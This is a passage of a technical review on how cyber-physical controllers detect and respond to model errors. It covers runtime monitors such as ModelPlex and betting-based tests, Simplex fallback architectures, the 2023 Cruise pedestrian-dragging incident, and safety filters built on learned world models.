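| Car driving in a circle | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Car on a straight track | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Adaptive cruise control | Not applicable | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

The two-layer search without the hint found a smaller violation than the existing tool on all four systems where both found one. The hint helped on four of the six systems and hurt on the other two.

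For the car on the straight track, reducing the steering response by 17% and the speed response by 18% counts as a distance of 0.19. The search found no violation at that point, but it found one at a smaller distance, 0.156, in another direction. A single number is therefore a poor summary of what a controller tolerates, and an engineer also needs to know which combinations of changes are dangerous.

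These numbers are upper limits on the smallest dangerous change. On the lander, the existing tool found no violation, although a change of 0.020 was enough to cause one. Like adversarial training, the search can miss the worst case, and it covers only the parameters that someone chose to vary.

*Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ait Si, Das and colleagues, 2025) uses a known model to synthesise a controller that withstands the largest possible disturbance. It gives exact solutions for linear systems with linear controllers and a restricted class of specifications. For nonlinear systems it uses scenario optimisation, so the guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

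*Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (Ait Si, Girard and Saoud, 2026) starts from an existing controller. When a synthesis algorithm divides the states into cells and works through them in rounds, it produces a series of sets that the system has to stay in or move between. The robustness margin for a cell and a command is how far the predicted next states could shift before they leave the set that the specification requires.

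Suppose a robot in a 10 m corridor will be between 6.2 and 6.8 m along it after the next step. If it only has to stay in the corridor, it can tolerate any error below 3.2 m. If it has to reach a charger at the far end, and the rest of its plan works only from 6 m onwards, the error must be below 0.2 m. An earlier method ignored the specification and required the model with errors to match the original step by step. Ait Si and colleagues prove that their margins are larger than that method's.

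The margins cover every error below the limit, and computing them takes little extra work because the sets already exist. However, they are available only for controllers synthesised in this way. The search by Zhang and colleagues works on any controller that runs in a simulator, but it can't rule out failures it doesn't find.

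## How can a running system tell that its model is wrong?

Before a system goes into use, engineers work out how much model error its controller can tolerate. In a car, for example, whether the real errors stay within that tolerance depends on the road, the weather and the condition of the brake pads on the day. A *monitor* is a program that watches the running system and raises an alarm when an assumption behind the controller's guarantee appears to be false.

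A running system can monitor whether the world still behaves like its model. The monitor can compare measurements with the model's equations, with its probabilities, or with the assumptions behind the proof. Checking the specification itself, for example by raising an alarm when the car touches the obstacle, would be simplest, but Mitsch and Platzer (2016) reject this idea in *ModelPlex* because by then it is too late to do anything.

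### Checking every step against a proved model

ModelPlex turns a proved model into a formula that a computer can check at every step. Mitsch and Platzer explain it with a water tank that holds at most m litres and currently contains x. A controller sets the flow f in litres per second, with negative values for draining, and runs again after at most ε seconds. The proved rule lets it choose any f from −1 to (m − x)/ε. At the highest permitted flow, the tank is exactly full after ε seconds, and the controller runs again by then.

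The proof covers every run of the model, so it covers the real tank as long as each real step is one that the model could have taken. In the notation for guarantees, square brackets refer to every state that a program can reach. Angle brackets refer to at least one, so the condition to check is

⟨controller; plant⟩ (new state = measured state)

This formula contains a differential equation and a free choice of flow, which makes it too slow to evaluate during operation. ModelPlex therefore uses a theorem prover to convert it into plain arithmetic in advance. For the tank, the result is

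−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f·t, 0 ≤ t ≤ ε, x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0

where x and x⁺ are the levels at two successive measurements and t is the time between them. While the tank is running, the monitor only has to insert the numbers. If every step passes, the steps together form a run of the model, and the proof shows that all such runs are safe. The tank has therefore been within its limits at every measurement so far. To extend this to the moments between measurements, engineers need a limit on how far the real tank can depart from the model.

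The formula's condition on f concerns only the controller's action, so a *controller monitor* can check it before the command reaches the valve. Its equation for x⁺ describes how the environment behaves, so a *model monitor* can check it only after the water has moved.

Suppose a 1-litre tank contains 0.6 litres and its controller runs every 2 seconds. The highest permitted flow is 0.4/2 = 0.2 litres per second. If a neural network commands a flow of 0.5, the controller monitor rejects the command and substitutes one that the proof covers, so the tank does not overflow. The check on the network's commands in the highway case study worked this way. Now suppose the network commands a permitted flow of 0.2, but a leaking valve adds another 0.05. After 2 seconds the tank should contain 1.0 litre, but the inflow has brought the total to 0.6 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.1 litres. The model monitor raises an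 alarm at the first opportunity, but by then the tank has overflowed.

For this reason, Mitsch and Platzer add a *prediction monitor*, which rejects a command unless the system would stay safe under every deviation up to a stated bound. A bound of 0.05 lowers the highest permitted flow to 0.15, and with the leak, the tank then fills exactly to the brim.

In their own simulation, also with a decision every 2 seconds, the controller monitor stopped an unsafe command at 4 seconds. An unmodelled inflow of 0.05 began at 12 seconds, and the model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, early enough for draining to keep the tank safe. The controller monitor alone would not have detected the inflow.

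The formulas are short. Controller monitors for a cruise control, a speed-limit system and a ground robot contained 78 to 163 operations, and the prover derived each in under 24 seconds. The formulas assume exact real numbers, so a computer running them also has to allow for rounding. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes VeriPhy, a tool that turns the formulas into machine code with a proof that the code is correct.

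### Noise and slow drift

A monitor that checks whether the readings satisfy x⁺ = x + f·t exactly would raise an alarm at almost every step because of measurement noise alone. Engineers therefore build the expected errors into the model, prove that model safe and derive the monitor from it, as Mitsch and Platzer (2018) show in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*. This monitor checks whether some true values within the expected error of the readings would fit the model.

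This tolerance can hide a slow drift. Suppose the model assumes that another aircraft flies at a constant speed, and the speed sensor is accurate to within 0.1 units. Two readings of the same speed can then differ by up to 0.2. If the aircraft speeds up and the readings are 0.50, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.74, a monitor that compares only neighbouring readings raises no alarm, however long this continues. Mitsch and Platzer's remedy is to keep a running range for the true speed:

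| Reading | Range from this reading | Range from all readings so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.58 | 0.48 to 0.68 | 0.48 to 0.60 |
| 0.66 | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.60 |
| 0.74 | 0.64 to 0.84 | None |

No constant speed fits all four readings, so the monitor raises an alarm at the fourth.

In simulations with perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With random sensor errors, the water-tank monitor raised an alarm at 7% of the steps that fitted the model, and 6% of the steps it passed did not fit. The theory also assumes that the sensor error never exceeds the stated bound. If a sensor always reads 2 m too far, successive readings may still agree with each other, in which case the monitor will not detect the error.

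### Betting against the model

Some mismatches can't show up in a single step. If a model gives a robot's move a success probability between 0.65 and 0.85, a success and a failure both fit the model. Only a series of outcomes can reveal that the true probability lies outside that range.

For models of this kind, Kurečka and colleagues describe the monitor as a gambler who bets against the model. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, stakes all of it at every step, and announces beforehand what each outcome will pay. A bet is *fair* if its expected payoff is at most 1 under every distribution that the model allows. Take a bet that multiplies the stake by 1.1 if the move succeeds and by 0.4 if it fails. Its expected payoff is greatest at the highest permitted success rate, where it is

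0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995

so the bet is fair. The *wealth process* is the gambler's wealth after each step, which is the product of all the payoffs so far. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted probability of a false alarm. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20.

This limit on false alarms holds for a run of any length. If the model is right, every bet is fair, so the gambler's expected wealth never rises above 1, even if the gambler stops on reaching 20. If more than one run in 20 reached that threshold, those runs alone would raise the expected wealth above 20 × 1/20 = 1, which is impossible. So at most 5% of runs can ever produce a false alarm. This is a case of *Ville's inequality*. By contrast, 100 independent repetitions of an ordinary test with a 5% error rate would give at least one false alarm about 99% of the time.

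Now suppose that a wind raises the true success rate to 0.95. In 20 typical steps, the robot succeeds 19 times and fails once, which multiplies the wealth by 1.1¹⁹ × 0.4, or about 2.4. The logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

0.95 × ln 1.1 + 0.05 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.045

per step. The alarm requires ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so it takes about 67 steps. The average logarithm matters here, not the average payoff. A bet that pays 1/0.85 on success and nothing on failure is also fair, and its expected payoff in the wind is 1.12, but the first failure leaves the gambler with nothing for ever.

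The bet that grows fastest pays each outcome its true probability divided by the closest probability that the model allows. In the wind, that is 0.95/0.85 for a success and 0.05/0.15 for a failure. The approximate delays with the best bet are:

| True success rate | Steps to alarm, α = 0.05 | Steps to alarm, α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 59 | 136 |
| 0.90 | 275 | 634 |
| 0.88 | 800 | 1,844 |

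Making false alarms 50 times rarer only slightly more than doubles the delay. A small mismatch costs much more time than a strict α.

These figures assume that the wind blows from the start. If a gambler placed the original bet for 100 steps while the success rate was 0.75, the logarithm of the wealth would typically fall to about −16, and the alarm would then take about 420 steps after the wind picked up, instead of 67. Better strategies bet little or nothing while the model seems right. Kurečka and colleagues also mention an extension, the *e-detector*, for changes that begin at an unknown time.

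### What the gambler has to know

The best bet depends on the true probabilities, which nobody knows. Kurečka and colleagues therefore divide the starting wealth of 1 equally among 300 strategies and track their total wealth. The total also comes from fair bets, so the limit on false alarms still applies. It reaches 20 at the latest when the best strategy has multiplied its share by 6,000. At a growth of 0.045 per step, this takes about 194 steps, instead of the 67 that strategy would need if it held all the starting wealth.

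The strategies also differ in what information they use. In one example, a robot moves along a line of 13 cells and tries to go left 90% of the time. The wind blows to the right, so moves right succeed with probability 0.95 and moves left with probability 0.55. In the model, both probabilities can range from 0.65 to 0.85.

| Information that the bets use | Average steps to alarm |
|---|---|
| Every cell and move, each learned separately | 2,100 |
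| Only the predicted probability of each outcome | 1,200 |
| Predicted probability and the robot's coordinates | 350 |
| The true probabilities, for reference | 130 |

A monitor that treats every cell separately has to detect the same wind in each one. A monitor that uses only the predicted probabilities learns faster, but doesn't distinguish left moves from right moves. If the robot goes left and right equally often, its overall success rate is (0.95 + 0.55)/2 = 0.75, as the model predicts, so this monitor can't detect the wind however long it runs.

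Kurečka and colleagues tested their monitors on 925 instances, which included standard benchmark systems with altered probabilities and grids with a wind that the model left out. They ran each instance 300 times for 10,000 steps, with α set to 0.05. In the 148 instances where the model was right, every monitor's false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

The paper compares monitors on the 210,221 runs with a wrong model in which a reference monitor that knew the true probabilities raised an alarm. This excludes about a tenth of the runs with a wrong model. The paper's own monitor missed 5.0% of the remaining runs. The paper also adapts two earlier designs to models that give ranges of probabilities. The design that learned each state separately missed 21.5%. One version of the design based on predicted probabilities missed 15.8%, and another missed fewer.

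On the grids, giving the new monitor the robot's coordinates almost doubled the number of runs in which it detected the wind. But coordinates help only because the wind pushes in a fixed direction. If the mismatch depended on the battery charge, an engineer would have to think of giving the monitor that instead.

Kurečka and colleagues also prove that for every monitor with a false-alarm probability of at most α, some betting monitor raises the alarm at least as early on every run that is possible under the model. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right bets.

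### Estimating whether the proof still applies

A proof often has several assumptions, and a running system may be unable to confirm any of them with certainty. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) estimates the probability that each assumption holds and combines the estimates into one number.

One of their test systems was a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and has to stay between 10 and 50 m from it. The safety proof for its neural-network controller makes two assumptions:

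- Position: the vehicle's current distance and heading are in the region where verification succeeded.
- Behaviour: the vehicle and its sensors follow the model, for some value of a sensor parameter within a stated range.

One program monitors the position assumption. It tracks many guesses about the vehicle's state, weights each by how well it fits the sensor readings, and reports the share of the total weight that lies inside the verified region. A second program monitors the behaviour assumption by testing whether any permitted value of the sensor parameter could explain the last four observations.

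The raw outputs are not reliable probabilities. A monitor is *calibrated* if the assumption holds in 80% of the moments when it reports 80%. Ruchkin and colleagues correct each monitor with a curve fitted to recorded runs, then combine the results. If the assumptions are independent, the natural method is to multiply the confidences, so 0.9 and 0.6 give 0.54. An equal average would give 0.75, and would still give about 0.5 if one assumption were certainly true and the other certainly false.

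The theory limits how far the combined confidence can be from the true probability of safety. It uses three numbers:

- e₁ is a limit on the probability that a real run is safe although the model can't produce it.
- e₂ is a limit on the probability that a run of the model is safe although it breaks the assumptions.
- e₃ is a limit on the average gap between the combined confidence and how often the assumptions actually hold.

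Ruchkin and colleagues prove that the average gap between the confidence and the probability of safety is at most

e₁ + e₂ + e₃

If the assumptions hold, the proof guarantees safety. If they fail, the system may still be safe, with a probability of at most e₁ + e₂. The probability of safety is therefore at least the probability that the assumptions hold, and exceeds it by at most e₁ + e₂. The last term covers the error in estimating the probability that the assumptions hold. A separate theorem on overconfidence doesn't need e₁ and e₂, because they can only make the monitor too pessimistic.

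A small average gap can hide serious errors. If the bound is 0.1, the monitor might be exactly right 90% of the time and completely wrong the other 10%. The proofs about combining monitors also require the assumptions to be independent given the combined confidence, which may not hold if one fault breaks both assumptions.

### The vehicle with the sticking fin

In the experiment, the vehicle started 12 to 22 m from the pipeline, heading towards it, so the vehicle had to turn sharply. In each run there was a 33% chance that a fin would stick and limit the turn. Ruchkin and colleagues collected 194 runs. From the first 20 seconds of each, they took 20 estimates of the probability that the vehicle would stay within its limits for another 30 seconds. They tuned the monitors on a random half of the data, tested them on the other half, and repeated this 20 times.

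| Monitor | Ranking score | Average gap | Worst overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Behaviour only | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Weighted average | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Product | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Product, cautious calibration | 0.82 | 0.31 | −0.08 |

The ranking score is the probability that a random safe moment gets a higher confidence than a random unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5. Ruchkin and colleagues found the worst overconfidence by sorting the estimates into ten confidence bands and taking the band whose average confidence was furthest above its actual safety rate.

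When the assumptions failed, the vehicle stayed safe 6% of the time, so a rough estimate of e₁ + e₂ is 0.06. The product's average gap from the assumptions was 0.11, which makes the bound about 0.11 + 0.06 = 0.17. Its measured gap from actual safety was 0.11, within the bound.

The product was still overconfident by 18 percentage points in its worst band, which is like reporting 80% when the true figure is 62%. The standard deviation of this result across the random splits was 12 points. A calibration that penalised overconfidence more heavily removed the overconfidence but almost tripled the average gap. An operator who intervened whenever confidence fell below a fixed threshold would then get many more false alarms.

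The cautious calibration worked less well on a second system, a simulated car that has to gain speed to climb a hill. It made the car's behaviour monitor more cautious on average, but less cautious when the reported confidence was 90% or higher, and an operator is least likely to intervene at those levels. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using confidence monitors as an early warning rather than as the final check on safety.

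### Comparing delay, false alarms and observability

| | ModelPlex | Betting monitor | Combined confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must observe | All variables that the model changes, exactly or within a known error | The discrete state and action at each step | Enough to judge each assumption, plus recorded runs for calibration |
| Delay | One step for a large deviation, longer for drift | Tens to thousands of steps, or one step for an outcome that the model rules out | No guaranteed limit |
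| False alarms | None from deviations that the model's error bounds include, apart from extra caution in the check | At most a fraction α of runs | Depend on the chosen threshold |
| Can miss | Wrong probabilities for permitted outcomes | Mismatches that the chosen information hides | Moments when the confidence is too high |

The designs therefore suit different faults. Brakes that deliver 5 m/s² where the model requires 8 contradict the model in a single step, so ModelPlex detects the fault at once. If a door closes twice as often as expected, it never contradicts a model that allows it to close at any time, and only the betting monitor can detect the fault.

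All three are limited by what the system can observe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a running system can't check every property that engineers can prove. It adds that a monitor is valid only if the system correctly translates physical and neural states into the events the monitor receives. If a camera network reports that a blocked road is clear, a monitor that relies on the same report has no independent evidence of the error.

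### When the first sign is an accident

The most serious objection to monitoring is that a rare event can cause harm before there is enough evidence to raise an alarm. The delivery robot's model allowed a crash probability of 0.001 to 0.003 per step in the hall. Suppose the floor is wet and the true probability is 0.01. Even the best fair bet on crashes takes about 590 steps to reach an alarm at α = 0.05, and by then the robot has crashed about six times.

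Better statistics can't remove this problem. Suppose a system behaves exactly as the model allows until one disastrous event. Until then, its observations are the same as those of a system for which the model is right. A monitor with a false-alarm limit of α raises an alarm in at most a fraction α of runs when the model is right, so the chance of a warning before the disaster is also at most α.

Even an immediate alarm can come too late. On the wet road from the start of this report, a monitor that checked the car's speed every tenth of a second would find at its first check that the car had slowed by 0.5 m/s instead of 0.8. But the car began to brake 30 m from the obstacle and needed 40 m to stop. Mitsch and Platzer's theorems on recovery treat bad commands and deviations in the plant differently. A fallback can replace a bad command before it takes effect, but for a deviation in the plant,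 the theorem requires the fallback to start from the last state before the deviation, which the real system has already left.

One option is to monitor something more common than accidents. Suppose the model says the robot's wheels slip in at most 5% of steps, but on the wet floor they slip in 20%. The best bet on slipping then takes about 21 steps to detect that the model is wrong. The robot has a 19% chance of crashing in that time, which is much better than six crashes. However, the engineer has to know in advance that slipping is a warning sign, and some accidents have no such sign.

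Sharing evidence between machines also helps. If 100 robots on equally wet floors pool their crash records, the alarm comes after about six steps each. They still have about six crashes between them, because it takes the same amount of evidence to trigger the alarm, but every robot gets the warning, including those that haven't crashed.

A machine can also test an assumption before its safety depends on it. For example, a car can brake hard for a moment on an empty road and find that it can decelerate at only 5 m/s². Gentle braking would not reveal this limit, because a car can decelerate at 2 m/s² on both wet and dry roads. The test carries some risk, and its result may not hold on the next stretch of road.

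The prediction monitor does not need evidence of a fault, because it keeps a reserve for the time between a deviation and the response. For the tank, a possible extra inflow of 0.05 litres per second and a check every 2 seconds require a reserve of 0.1 litres. If the response takes another 4 seconds to work, the reserve must be 0.3 litres. The reserve protects against even the first deviation, but only if the deviation is no larger than assumed. If a pipe bursts and adds 1 litre per second, the tank can overflow before the next measurement.

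## What should the system do once its model has failed?

An alarm is useful only if the system has something safer to do than carry on. Engineers usually provide a second, simpler controller that takes over from the main one. Lui Sha and colleagues developed this arrangement in the 1990s and named it *Simplex*. *S3A* (2012), a paper on protecting control systems from intruders, describes the idea as using simplicity to control complexity, and lists remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics among its early uses.

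### The switching rule

A Simplex system has three parts:

- The *main controller* performs best, but nobody has verified it. It may be a neural network.
- The *fallback controller* gives up some performance so that engineers can verify it.
- The *decision module* chooses which controller's commands reach the plant.

Simplex keeps the plant safe however badly the main controller behaves, provided that the fallback and the decision module are correct. Dutle, Muñoz and Crespo (2024) describe it as an emerging way to allow machine-learned software in aircraft.

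The decision module has to switch early enough for the fallback to keep the plant within its safety limits. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if the fallback can take over from that state and keep the plant within those limits forever. The main controller may keep control only if the plant will still be in a recoverable state when the fallback's first command takes effect.

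Suppose the fallback for the braking car is to brake at the full 8 m/s². A state is then recoverable if the distance d to the obstacle is at least v²/16. The decision module checks the state every 0.1 s, and the brakes take 0.4 s to respond. If the module leaves the main controller in charge now, the fallback can't slow the car for another t = 0.5 s. In the worst case, the main controller accelerates at a = 2 m/s² for all of that time. With b for the braking rate, the module must therefore switch unless

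d ≥ vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the distance the car covers before the brakes respond, and the last is its stopping distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. At 20 m/s, the total is 10.25 + 27.6 = 37.8 m. Without any delay, the car would need only 25 m.

A common shortcut is to multiply the delay by the state's maximum rate of change and use the result as a margin in every state. If the car never exceeds 30 m/s, its spare distance, d − v²/16, shrinks by at most 37.5 m per second, or 18.75 m in half a second. At 20 m/s, the module switches at d = 43.75 m. This margin is easier to compute, but it interrupts the main controller 6 m earlier than necessary.

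### Returning control and blending commands

The decision module can also return control to the main controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it does so once the system is safe and stable. The condition for returning control should be stricter than the condition for taking it away, or the two controllers may alternate several times a second at the boundary. If an alarm about the model triggered the switch, a safe state is not enough, because the model may still be wrong. For example, a car that has slowed down on a wet road is in a safe state, even if its model still assumes a dry road.

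Some of the best candidates for a fallback, such as a second neural network, are hard to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace verifying the fallback in advance. In one case study, neural networks flew groups of simulated F-16s and occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

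A sudden change of controller can jolt the plant. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) therefore sends the plant a weighted average of the two commands. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use the formula

command = (1 − λ) × main command + λ × fallback command, with λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is roughly the smallest safety margin that would occur if the fallback took over now, which the system finds by simulating the fallback manoeuvre on a model. If h is in metres and β is 0.1, the fallback's weight is less than 1% at a margin of 50 m and 37% at 10 m. At h = 0 the weight is 100%, so blending doesn't weaken the guarantee. Barrier-function filters also correct commands continuously, but they usually solve an optimisation problem at each step to find the smallest sufficient change.

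Singletary and colleagues tested their method in September 2024 on the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. The fallback was a level turn through 180 degrees. A human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, and the system passed all 14 test points.

The model behind the guarantee treated the aircraft as a single point and left out wind. In this model, the g-force approaches the commanded value without overshooting, so the system limited the command to between 0.2 and 4 g. In flight, the measured g-force went past these limits, but only by fractions of a g.

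AI has also flown the X-62A, but under a different safety system. The Air Current reports that the aircraft relied on "safety trips" from the late 1990s, which monitor over 200 limits.

The defence company Shield AI has tested a safety layer around AI software more directly. Logan (2025), in *Resilient Shield*, writes that in August 2025 the company's Hivemind software planned a route into simulated terrain while flying a small remote-controlled aircraft, and a ground-collision system intervened and prevented the impact. Logan doesn't give the number of attempts or the rate of unnecessary interventions, so the flight shows that the layer can work but not how reliably. Because the terrain was simulated, the test also couldn't reveal errors in a terrain map.

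### When the fallback uses the same wrong model

The main weakness of Simplex is that the switching rule and the fallback usually depend on a model too, possibly the one that has just failed. On the wet road, the decision module still assumes braking at 8 m/s², so it switches to the fallback at 37.8 m. In the worst case, the car starts to brake at 21 m/s with 27.6 m left. At the actual 5 m/s², it hits the obstacle at 12.9 m/s, or 46 km/h. The fallback behaves exactly as engineers verified, but it takes over in a state from which the car cannot stop in time.

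Software has a similar problem. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects the plant only from faults in the main controller. If the operating system crashes, the fallback and the decision module can fail too. *S3A* describes a version that runs these two on a separate chip, so they no longer share an operating system with the main controller, but the car still crashes if both chips use the same wrong figure for the brakes.

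One response is to use a larger margin. With b = 5 m/s² in the rule, the car switches at 54.4 m instead of 37.8 m, which is early enough on the wet road. On ice, where the brakes might deliver only 2 m/s², it would have to switch at 120 m. A car that always allowed for ice would constantly hand over to the fallback on dry roads.

Another option is to choose a fallback that assumes less. The system that keeps F-16s from flying into the ground uses a fixed manoeuvre, which rolls the wings level and pulls up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two approaches to such fallbacks. One requires thorough verification of the fallback and the switching logic, while the other doesn't assume that the fallback is safe. Under the second approach, which Mehmood and colleagues take, the check during operation has to establish safety, so it needs a good model even if the fallback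 doesn't. Designers can also layer several fallbacks, which *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reviews as a way to make Simplex less conservative.

The simplest fallback is to bring the system to a state that designers have declared safe in advance, such as standing still. The safety of a stationary car depends on far fewer assumptions about tyres, maps and other drivers than that of a moving one. But an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, a car that stops on a level crossing is in danger, and getting to the safe state can also cause harm.

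### Changing the mass without telling the check

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) tested in simulation what happens when both the check and the fallback use a wrong model. In *Learning When to Act*, they trained neural networks to balance a pendulum, balance a pole on a cart and hover a quadrotor drone. At each update, the network chose a command and how long to hold it, up to 0.4 s for the pendulum. Longer holds reduce communication, but the system can't react until the next update.

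Before each command took effect, a check predicted the tilt at the next update. If the prediction exceeded a threshold, 8.6 degrees for the pendulum, a conventional fallback controller replaced the command and held its own for only 0.05 s. The researchers then made each plant 30% lighter or heavier without changing the network, the check or the fallback. They ran 100 simulations in each condition and recorded how often the check overrode the network:

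| Plant | Normal mass | 30% lighter | 30% heavier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0% | 30.5% | 5.0% |
| Pole on a cart | 0% | 13.9% | 0.8% |
| Quadrotor, moving in a vertical plane | 0.17% | 0.15% | 0.14% |
| Quadrotor, moving in three dimensions | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The equations of motion explain most of the difference. For a pendulum of mass m and length l, with a tilt of θ and a motor torque of u, they are

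angular acceleration = (3g/2l) sin θ + 3u/(ml²)

The mass appears only in the second term. When it falls by 30%, the same torque has 43% more effect, so the network's commands push the pendulum too hard and the check's predictions are wrong. For the quadrotor in a vertical plane, the equation is

angular acceleration = M/I

where M is the turning moment from the propellers and I is the moment of inertia, which measures how hard the body is to rotate. The mass does not appear at all. The check mainly watches the tilt, so its predictions were as good as before. Mass does affect how the quadrotor climbs and sinks, but the check responds to position only at 2 m from the target. On a real quadrotor, removing mass would usually reduce I as well, so the result probably makes the check look more robust than it would be in practice.

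Haroon and colleagues offer a different explanation: a 9-degree margin between the tilt at which the check intervenes and the tilt at which the fallback reaches the limit of its actuators. But they list these angles as 9.6 and 12.0 degrees, which are only 2.4 degrees apart. The pole on the cart has a margin of almost 18 degrees, and the check still overrode its network on 14% of steps when the pole was lighter.

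Every run with the lighter pendulum ended safely even though the fallback also had the wrong mass. Frequent feedback is a likely reason. If the controller holds a torque of 0.5 newton metres for 0.4 s, the wrong mass alone puts the predicted tilt off by about 3 degrees. Over 0.05 s, the error is less than 0.05 degrees, and the controller corrects it after the next measurement. The fallback could therefore work with a much less accurate model than the network could with its long intervals.

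These tests defined "safe" loosely. A run counted as safe if it lasted 50 s within set limits, which were a tilt of 60 degrees for the pendulum, and a tilt of 30 degrees and a deviation of 2.5 m for the quadrotor. The lighter pendulum's motor can't hold it up beyond about 35 degrees, so a "safe" pendulum run meant little more than that the pendulum didn't fall over. The results for the altered masses include the override rates but not how often the tilt passed the check's threshold of 8.6 degrees.

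The override rate for the lighter pendulum also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. All of these runs used a single trained network. Another network, trained with masses that varied by up to 40%, needed no overrides with the lighter pendulum but slightly more than the original network with the heavier one.

If a check rarely intervenes, that is only weak evidence that its model is right. The model's value for the quadrotor's mass was wrong by 30%, but the check hardly ever intervened because the error barely affected what the check measured. The fallback for the three-dimensional quadrotor was also doubtful, because according to the linearised model it is unstable at the update interval Haroon and colleagues chose. The check never triggered the fallback in the tests with altered mass, so those tests do not show how it would have coped.

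### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her, stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 6 m. Cruise's investigation report (2024), filed with the Californian regulator, includes a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired to find the causes.

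According to Exponent, the taxi began to brake a quarter of a second before impact and hit the pedestrian at about 30 km/h. A human driver would probably not have avoided that collision either. The dragging was a separate failure, caused by the manoeuvre meant to reduce risk after a crash.

After a collision, the software could respond in several ways, including making an emergency stop or pulling over to the edge of the road, which keeps a damaged car out of traffic. It chose between them partly by where on the car the impact had occurred. The pedestrian was lying on the road, and just before the impact the laser sensors used to locate it could detect only her raised leg. The software wrongly placed her beside the taxi, classed the crash as a side impact and chose to pull over.

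The taxi stopped 1.78 s after the impact and started moving again about 0.05 s later. It was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map marked the lane's edge in the wrong place. It reached 12 km/h while dragging the woman. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

Cruise's post-collision response had the same weakness, although it was not a separate Simplex controller. The choice of manoeuvre depended on the object tracking that had just lost the pedestrian, and the manoeuvre depended on an incorrect map. An emergency stop would not have required accurate tracking or a correct map.

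A much simpler check ended the manoeuvre. One rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, and the software treated this as a fault and stopped the taxi. The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn’t Think Its Robotaxi Dragging a Pedestrian* quotes the law firm that led the investigation, which found that the wheel was spinning on the pedestrian's leg and that the software could have moved the taxi up to 30 m. The software wrongly diagnosed a failed wheel-speed sensor, but stopping was the right response. The signal was useful because it didn't come from the cameras, the laser sensors or the map.

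Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 driverless systems and describes a software update that would have kept the taxi where it was. Cruise estimated that, without the update, the fault could contribute to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. As a rule of thumb, it takes about 30 million miles without such a collision to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10 million miles. According to Cruise's investigation, the fleet had driven just over five million miles in total up to the taxi's collision.

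## Can a guarantee rest on a learned world model?

Engineers can write equations that roughly describe how a car moves, but they can't do this for many robot tasks. For example, nobody has usable equations for predicting what three cameras will see as a tomato rolls around in a dustpan. The alternative is to learn the model from recordings.

### A safety value without equations

In robotics, a *world model* usually consists of two neural networks. An *encoder* E compresses camera images and other readings into a list of numbers z, the *latent state*. A dynamics network f predicts how that state changes. Leaving out the randomness in both networks, one step is:

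- prediction: ẑₜ = f(zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- update: zₜ = E(ẑₜ, oₜ)

Here a is the command, o the latest observation, and the hat marks a prediction. After training, f can run for many steps without a camera, so a computer can test commands on predicted futures. The generative camera models described earlier turn a known state into an image, whereas a world model turns images into a state whose numbers have no agreed physical meaning.

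Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, explain how engineers build a safety filter on such a model. It needs a margin l(z), which is negative in failed states. Nobody writes a formula for l. People label recordings as safe or failed, and a classifier learns the difference, so the specification comes from data as well. The filter also needs a safety value V, which satisfies

V(z) = the smaller of l(z) and [max over a of V(f(z, a))]

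This is the reachability game's equation without the opponent, so V is reliable only if f is. Reinforcement learning on imagined runs finds an approximate V and a safe policy. As in the filter based on that game, the safe policy takes over when V at the predicted next state is at or below a threshold δ.

Any error in f carries over into V. In one of Cao and Bansal's simulations, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The plain filter, LatentSafe, intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover. The conditions were the same as in training, so ordinary learning errors were enough to cause the late intervention.

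The encoder can fail too. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, notes that a latent state may keep enough information to earn reward or reconstruct the image but lose what is needed to predict a hazard. It also cites a finding that a model's one-step accuracy need not correlate with the performance of a controller that uses it.

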